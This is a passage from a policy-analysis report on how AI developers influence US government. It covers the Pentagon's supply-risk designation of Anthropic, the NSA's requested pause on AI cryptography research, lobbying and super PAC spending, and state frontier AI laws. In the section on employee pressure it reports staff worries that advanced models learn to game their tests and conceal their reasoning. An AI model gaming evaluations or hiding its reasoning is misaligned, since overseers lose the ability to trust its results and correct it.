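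On this reasoning, a developer that writes limits into its contract but can't enforce them is a smaller risk than one that enforces them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the label.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. On November 18 the administration urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation under the procurement act was still in force then.

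### Who had the stronger position

Anthropic had other customers to fall back on. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation and described the company's likely loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". Anthropic could still sell to other federal agencies, and defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. In November, with the designation still in force, Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market, about 400 times the value of the contract. Money from share sales is not revenue, but the company clearly did not need the Pentagon's money to survive.

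The department could have used another company's model or none. Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the department should have done no more than decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The supply-risk designation went further because it also took away Anthropic's business with contractors who had no part in the negotiation. Anthropic still kept both restrictions and sued.

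Anthropic had offered to drop most of its restrictions, but the talks failed and neither side got the agreement it wanted. Anthropic gave up the contract and its place in defence work. During what the appeals court called "an active military conflict", the department gave up a model it already used on classified networks.

The developer and the department both had something to lose, but they may have failed to settle because the two disputed uses mattered more to each side than everything else in the contract, so no deal would have left both better off. Another possibility is that the department was also bargaining with its future suppliers. Its research chief, Emil Michael, welcomed the ruling as a sign that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", and Henderson's dissent also supports this explanation. If it is right, the effect will appear in other developers'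 contracts. A researcher could check whether they contain fewer restrictions than before March 2026, and whether the companies had wanted more.

The case is good evidence that a government can hurt a supplier in ways an ordinary customer can't, but weaker evidence about how much each side depended on the other. The appeals court decided whether the designation was lawful, and a different ruling would not have made Claude any harder to replace. Anthropic's refusal to give way is also a poor measure of its influence on the military. Its restrictions changed what Claude would do for government users, but if the department can get the same work from a model without those limits, Anthropic has changed only which company the department buys from.

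### The NSA and cryptography research

A government can also ask a developer to hold back. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview and published in July 2026. One is against HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other is against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

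In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They promised safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

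The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that only tightly defined teams coordinating closely with the agency would continue. On December 6 Reuters reported that Google had paused too. According to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), Reuters' anonymous sources said that Google's work came to a near standstill in November, and one of them said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October.

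The companies' statement did not mention a pause. They wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. The news agency AFP took this to mean that the tests were continuing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). Both accounts may be true, since a company could have stopped most of its research and still be testing its models if the NSA allowed small teams to carry on.

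Measuring the influence of the NSA's request with Dahl's formula requires an estimate of what the companies would have done without it. They would probably have kept the methods private anyway, because the new weaknesses, unlike the July ones, concern cryptography that people rely on. The case for NSA influence on the research itself is stronger. Companies in a race rarely stop promising work on their own, and these companies' public argument against slowing research suggests that they did not want to. But the case rests mostly on anonymous accounts, and if Anthropic stopped in October and the NSA asked only afterwards, the agency can't have been the cause.

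The companies also influenced the government. On December 2 the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, and the companies say the announcement referred to their discoveries. They had disclosed information that the government needed and nobody else had offered, which fits the exchange model well.

The NSA is considering rules that would make some of this compulsory. The rules could require people doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies to hold security clearances, and require the companies to show the NSA any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. A duty to hand over findings would weaken the companies' bargaining position, because they could no longer choose when to share them or ask for anything in return.

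Foreign developers limit what either side can achieve. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because companies abroad would do the research instead. People who rely on the cryptography had no say. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, complained of having to make security decisions based on "whisper networks".

### When a voluntary pause counts as influence

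On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to safety and alignment.

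Anthropic's hold on release is itself deployment policy, because it determines who can use the models. Anthropic made the rule and applied it to itself, so calling it "influence on policy" adds nothing. The delay in training, however, is meant to reduce a danger that also depends on other companies, so its effect depends on what they do.

That effect is probably small, because one late training run does not stop research at Anthropic or anywhere else. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but argued that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

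Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short, and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extreme capabilities. Over six generations, Anthropic's waits would total 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every frontier developer would total 360 to 540. The company's own rule therefore matters much more as an argument for a law than as a way to slow development.

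A developer's voluntary act influences policy if someone else's rules or behaviour would have been different without it. The evidence of such influence is strongest for rival developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) also committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same commitment, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The pledge was unusual, specific and quickly matched, so coincidence is unlikely.

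The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither company has given evaluators the full, employee-like access it promised. Google's record is a more serious problem for the claim that Anthropic's example slows others down. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, supported the September essay, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

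Amodei thinks competition for recruits can spread good practices between companies. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practices. If this works, it should work best for practices that candidates like and that cost little. A long pause in training is expensive, so a rival would need a much stronger reason to copy it.

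The evidence of influence on governments is much weaker. Trump rejected the September proposal, and Chinese state media attacked it. In his November essay, Amodei calls for risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a power to block models whose safety lags behind their abilities. If Congress later adopts a wait of 60 to 90 days, that will be useful evidence of influence, because the number is so specific. A general duty to test models would be much less useful evidence, since many others have asked for one.

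The delay was probably not a response to the policy debate. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed it in the prospectus for its share sale on October 26. The company said there that the delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and it listed losing ground to competitors as a risk to investors. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so the length of the delay can't be independently measured. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the schedule probably did change.

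The effect on Anthropic's share price is also a poor measure of sacrifice. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. The earlier decision to hold back the Mythos model from February to June was probably a greater sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that it had likely lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

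### Pressure from employees

Employees can affect these decisions because developers need them and rivals want to hire them. In 2026 they also put public pressure on their employers. The speakers in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* recall that staff signed an open letter on pacing at the end of July, before the September essay. The resignation of the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon then brought the subject to a much wider audience.

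On November 24 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two main worries, that models rewarded for passing tests learn to game them and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

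OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even at a cost. Six days later Amodei announced the hold on general release. The timing is consistent with the employees having caused the hold, but management saw the same test results and may have reached the same view on its own.

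Anthropic mentioned the training delay in its answer to Axios, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, and had told investors about it in October, so the November report can't have caused it, but private pressure from staff earlier in the autumn could have. To find out, a researcher would need internal messages from before October 26, or interviews with people who took part in the decision and have since left the company.

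Employees also have an audience in Congress. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Legislators can't easily get the same information from the companies' lobbyists, who have an incentive to present the models as under control. Employees could give Congress an independent account at a hearing, but they would risk their jobs and perhaps their shares by testifying.

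## Lobbying, election spending and laws on AI developers in the United States

Members of Congress hear from paid lobbyists far more often than from the engineers who build AI models. Federal law requires lobbyists to report their clients, fees and topics, so researchers can measure lobbying more easily than most other kinds of influence.

Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fourth-quarter earnings were a record $37.2 million, up 38% from a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, and OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the biggest increases. The total covers only outside firms, so it excludes the pay of the companies' own lobbyists.

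### What the disclosures count

Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants stricter AI regulation, counted lobbyists instead of spending. In its report *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the disclosure forms filed with the House of Representatives for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 lobbyists had reported such work at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022.

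| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 | 168% |
| Lobbyists who mentioned data centres | 68 | 406 | 497% |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 | 237% |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 | 265% |

The last row counts a lobbyist once for each client, so a person who works for five companies counts five times. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these lobbyist-client pairs in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

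None of these counts measures effort. A lobbyist who raised AI once in a year counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier cites a late-2024 report that Microsoft paid one lobbying firm $60,000. A single entry covers AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the liability of websites, and other entries cover antitrust and patents. The form doesn't show how much of the money went to AI, which side Microsoft took, or whom the lobbyists met. If AI took up a tenth of their time, crediting the whole contract to AI would overstate the spending on it tenfold.

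Keyword searches of lobbying filings both miss relevant filings and include irrelevant ones. Tanglis and O'Grady miss a company that lobbied on data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure". Conversely, cainhillier found that "safety" can refer to children's safety online, and that nearly all filings on federal preemption (national law overriding state law) before mid-2025 were about banks.

The lobbying disclosure law does not count testimony at public hearings, formal comments on an agency's proposed rules, or campaigns that urge citizens to contact Congress. Data centre companies also try to influence policy through proceedings at the federal energy regulator, which the disclosures do not cover.

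Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data can't show this, because the forms don't record what the clients wanted. Lobbyists also work on issues where they expect legislation, so lobbying may have risen because more laws were proposed.

### Whether money predicts success

The best evidence on whether richer groups win comes from *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), a study of 98 issues that Dür held up as a model for choosing cases. The team picked registered lobbyists at random, giving more weight to the active ones, and asked each about the last issue they had worked on. This brought in obscure issues that a researcher working from newspapers would have missed. The team interviewed more than 300 people and counted everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue, inside or outside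 government, as one side, which gave 214 sides.

One study compared each group's resources, such as lobbying spending, campaign donations and former officials on its payroll, with whether it got all, part or none of what it wanted. No correlation reached 0.10, so each resource on its own accounted for less than 1% of the variation in success (the square of the correlation).

Groups rarely lobby alone, so Leech and colleagues also compared whole sides within each issue. The richer side won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on how the researchers measured wealth. They argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80% of the time, or at least 60%. The results are much stronger evidence against 80% than against 60%, because at most 65 issues remained after the researchers dropped those with no conflict or no clear comparison. With 65 issues, chance alone can move a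 win rate by about 12 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for the richer side.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a book from the same project, reports that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy and that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The system strongly favours whatever policy already exists. One example is the 3% federal tax on phone bills, which began in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish it, nobody organised to defend it, and the House voted to abolish it with only two members against. But the Senate ran out of time, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have covered the lost revenue was gone.

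Money predicts success poorly for two other reasons. When one side mobilises, the other usually does too, as the theory of counteractive lobbying implies. Rich groups also often join poor ones, because a company has money and a consumer group has public trust. Allies win or lose together, so the difference in their wealth can't explain the outcome. In AI policy, Anthropic has backed the same state bills as small safety groups, and start-ups have sided with the investors who oppose those bills.

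These findings may not apply to AI. The 98 issues date from around 2000, before super PACs existed, and members of the original team are now checking whether the results still hold (Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, *“Lobbying and Policy Change” 20 years later*). AI also attracts an unusually large number of interest groups. In an earlier study, Baumgartner and Leech found that the median issue involved only 15 interest groups, while the busiest 5% of issues attracted more than 45% of all lobbying.

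Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) describes a study with contrary evidence. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared policy outcomes on more than 2,000 questions with the positions of 30 top interest groups and ten top industries, and found that those positions predicted outcomes much better than public opinion did. Both studies could be right if only the top lobby groups have an advantage. The largest AI lobbying clients, such as the Chamber of Commerce, are among those groups, so the 98-issue study is weaker evidence about these clients than about the typical lobby group.

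### Two networks of super PACs

Companies and their owners can also try to change who sits in Congress. They do this mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 midterm elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
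|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation; one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei ($1 million); other supporters of AI safety |
| Raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
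| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The funding totals come from Scripps News (2026), and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The NDTV Profit article appeared when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Anthropic gave its money on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition probably matters less than it seems to, since a gift for policy work frees other donations for campaigning.

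Leading the Future launched in August 2025 on the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes that model as building up a very large fund and using it to punish candidates who favour regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. Public First launched some months later to oppose Leading the Future. Both networks run a separate arm for each party.

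Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the party primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI and ran for Congress in Manhattan. According to later reports, Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Bores and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, slightly more in total than Sledge's figure. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

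After that, the networks cut back their spending. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, though it reported $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

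Sledge's explanation is that the networks saw how unpopular AI had become. This is plausible, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a group that wants to pick legislators has reason to spend on primaries even if AI is popular, because in a district that always elects the same party, the primary decides who goes to Congress.

Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but backed out amid strong objections from OpenAI employees after the Bores race. Researchers rarely know what an actor would otherwise have done, but in this case Brockman had a specific plan. There is therefore good evidence that the employees influenced his decision, although he may also have doubted that the money was achieving much.

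The networks spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Democrats won both houses of Congress. The new members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado and had Public First's support.

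Even estimates of the networks' total spending differ by source. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million in spending across 68 congressional seats, while the networks' totals in the table add up to about $117 million. The gap probably includes state races and other costs, since Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

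### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. The comparison says little about influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. A better measure subtracts the number of wins to expect without the group's money:

$$\text{added wins} = W - \sum_i p_i$$

$W$ is the number of backed candidates who won, and $p_i$ is the chance that candidate $i$ would have won without the group. If 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had a 97% chance and the other eight had a 50% chance, the expected number of wins is $40 \times 0.97 + 8 \times 0.5 = 42.8$, and the actual 41 wins is 1.8 fewer. If all 17 of Public First's candidates had a 50% chance, the expected number is 8.5, and the actual ten wins is 1.5 more. Luck could easily produce either difference, since the number of wins would typically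 vary by about two in both cases.

Estimates of a candidate's chances of winning have to come from independent race ratings or polls that predate the advertising. Later ratings already reflect the spending, so using them would hide its effect.

A win also affects policy only if the other candidate would have acted differently. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, as Stan reports. Suppose Leading the Future's spending cut Bores's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, and that Bores is at 80 and Lasher at 70 on a 100-point scale of support for regulation. The seat's expected support for regulation then falls by $0.15 \times 10 = 1.5$ points, a poor return on $8 million. The same problem applies to Public First's help for Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won a primary in North Carolina. The money may have decided the race, but its effect on AI policy depends on how Foushee's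 challenger would have voted.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation. Access to the winners may still be useful, because a group needs far fewer allies to block a federal law than to pass one. A federal law must pass both houses and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

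### Testing for deterrence

Spending $8 million to defeat one state legislator makes more sense if the aim was to warn others. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, says in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* that the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety. If this worked, the main evidence would be bills that nobody introduced, so election results and lists of current bills can't settle whether it did.

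A researcher could compare legislators who have reason to fear the super PACs with those who don't. State legislators who plan to run for Congress are a natural choice for the first group. Suppose the share of them who sponsored an AI safety bill falls from 12% before the Bores race to 9% after it, while the share among other legislators rises from 10% to 15%. The estimated effect is

$$(9 - 12) - (15 - 10) = -8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

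The 3-point fall understates the deterrence because rising public worry about AI should have produced more sponsors. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the spending, which could be wrong if ambitious politicians respond more strongly to public opinion. Public First also complicates the test because it promises help to the same legislators whom the other network threatens. To measure each effect separately, a researcher would need places where only one network is active.

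Most state legislatures meet early in the year, so the first proper data on deterrence will come from their 2027 sessions. Early signs don't suggest much of it. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the Senate. But Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5% (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and he plans to bring the bill back. His win shows that sponsoring an AI bill need not end a career, but politicians who keep pursuing such bills are also the least likely to be deterred.

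Illinois's governor signed a frontier AI law weeks after Bores lost. This is also weak evidence against deterrence, because OpenAI had endorsed the bill. The sponsors therefore had little reason to expect an attack from a network that OpenAI's president helped to fund.

### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the earliest bill, California's SB 1047, in 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it.

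| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed and amended | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent training a model | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on release if risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
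| Independent audit | Yearly | No | Yes, by one account | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three laws in force or about to take effect all require developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who raise concerns. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds their scope and substance very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement. Neither of the two bans on release remains.

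NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York had passed an audit duty like the one in Illinois, and that negotiators quietly removed it after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York still requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) finds nothing in New York or California comparable to Illinois's yearly duty, and other law firms describe Illinois as the first state to require independent audits. The law firms are more likely to be right about the text of the laws.

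### Who asked for what

Developers, investors and safety groups stated many of their demands publicly, so it is possible to compare them with the laws.

| Bill | Who asked | Demand | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | No new state agency; lawsuits over harm, not over precautions | Mostly, by amendment |
| | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | No state law of this kind | Yes, by veto |
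| | Safety groups that sponsored the bill | The governor's signature | No |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Publication of safety frameworks, without fixed methods | Yes |
| | OpenAI | Credit for following EU or federal rules instead | Only for incident reports |
| | Safety groups | Protection for whistleblowers; audits | Protection yes, audits no |
| RAISE | Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | No separate New York law | Partly; the law survived but now follows California's |
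| | Safety groups | Signature of the bill as passed | Partly; the 72-hour deadline survived |
| SB 315 | OpenAI, Anthropic | A law in line with California's and New York's | Yes, with an audit added |
| | Trade associations | No audit, or a study first | No, though audits start only in 2028 |
| | Start-up coalition | Identical rules in all three states | No |
| | Secure AI, a safety group | Outside judgement of whether a model is safe to release | No |

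Developers and investors got most of what they wanted on SB 1047, but that doesn't prove they caused the veto. Newsom gave other reasons, and members of Congress and academics had also told him they opposed the bill. An official who gives the same reasons as a lobby may have adopted them from it or reached them independently. Internal records of the governor's deliberations would be much better evidence of influence than similar reasons.

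SB 53 also had more than one plausible source. In the month of the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party evaluation. SB 53 made the first three into duties, but Anthropic had wanted those too, so a researcher can't tell from the text whose advice mattered. The dropped audit requirement is more informative. Both the report and the safety groups had supported outside evaluation, so someone else must have wanted the requirement removed, and technology companies had fought such audits in earlier bills.

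The score depends heavily on the baseline, as it does in preference attainment. Compared with SB 1047, the developers did very well, since the later laws have no ban on release and much lower fines. Compared with having no state law, they took on new duties. These duties added little burden for the largest developers, because several of them published safety frameworks before any law required it.

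Developers' preferences also changed. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. It told Illinois senators that it preferred federal rules but that the three states could together set a national direction. Legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, so a company that complies with all three has little reason to run a different system elsewhere. A researcher who assumed that OpenAI still held its 2024 position would wrongly record SB 315 as a defeat for the company.

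Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly more closely matches the arrangement OpenAI asked California for in 2025. It would treat developers as compliant if they accepted the safety requirements under the EU's AI Act or reached an agreement with a federal agency. The match is good evidence that the idea came from OpenAI, though it doesn't show who passed it on or whether the company could get it into law.

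### Why the audit survived in Illinois

Illinois provides the best test of the industry's influence, because companies were on both sides. The trade associations focused on the audit. CCIA, which represents technology and communications companies, argued in a letter to Governor JB Pritzker, *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), that no recognised standards, licences or oversight existed for AI auditors. It wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. NetChoice (2026), another trade association, complained that auditors would have to apply undefined terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk".

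The American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition, said that its members would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers. This objection is weak for now, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The network's director, Jeremy Kudon, replied that the definition could reach small firms that build on large models, and that $500 million would soon not be much money in AI.

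The bill passed the Senate 52-5 and the House unanimously, and Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that amendments in May set out who may audit, protected companies' confidential information, moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. The state's emergency agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had all requested changes. Schweikert does not say who asked for which change, so researchers would need the written requests to measure each one's influence. A company that disliked audits would also have wanted the delay, so it is hard to call the trade associations' effort a complete failure.

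The audit is also limited to checking whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI pointed out that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something dangerous. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights adds that several developers' frameworks are too vague to audit, for example where the commitment is that a company "may" ask for expert input. Such a light duty would have been easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to accept than the ban in SB 1047.

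Still, the audit disappeared in two states and survived in the third, and there are several possible reasons:

- **Divided industry.** OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, so legislators could require audits without a fight with the companies most affected. The trade associations had to oppose it without two of the best-known developers.
- **Structural power.** California depends on AI companies much more than Illinois does, so its governor had more reason to avoid upsetting them.
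- **Later timing.** Public concern about AI grew in 2026, and legislators cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had called too dangerous for general release.

The first explanation seems the strongest, because the trade associations made detailed objections and lost almost every vote. But OpenAI may have supported the bill because it expected the bill to pass anyway. Three cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. A much better test would be a state with little AI industry considering an audit requirement that both OpenAI and Anthropic opposed.

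As written, the state laws favor smaller developers by exempting them from the heaviest duties. Stigler's theory of capture predicts the opposite, that large companies will use regulation to hold back smaller rivals. The large companies benefit instead from similar rules in three states and a stronger case for a single national standard.

### The fight over federal preemption

Leading the Future's main demand is a national framework that overrides state AI laws. The bias towards existing policy works against the industry here, because state laws stand unless Congress acts or a court strikes them down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal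 broadband money.

Pressure from the federal government and companies may weaken state AI laws even without a new statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The suits may have caused the change, but the timing is only moderate evidence because Colorado politicians had been arguing about the law since it passed.

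Congress has since considered narrower versions. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

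The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster growth. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). At a debate on December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made the more modest argument that differing state rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

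On November 19, after the election, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Under the revision, Illinois could keep its audit requirement if the federal law had none. The timing suggests that the new Democratic majority made a bigger difference than either network's lobbying. The full text is not yet public, and a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, then either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

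## Comments, research and expertise supplied to regulators

Federal agencies can make binding rules without 60 votes in the Senate, because Congress leaves them to turn broad statutes into specific requirements. They usually do this through notice and comment, a procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and must consider them before issuing the final rule. Courts can strike down the rule if the agency ignored important points. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, a Yale Law Journal article, reports that about a decade ago the Supreme Court described answering significant comments as a duty that the Act itself imposes.

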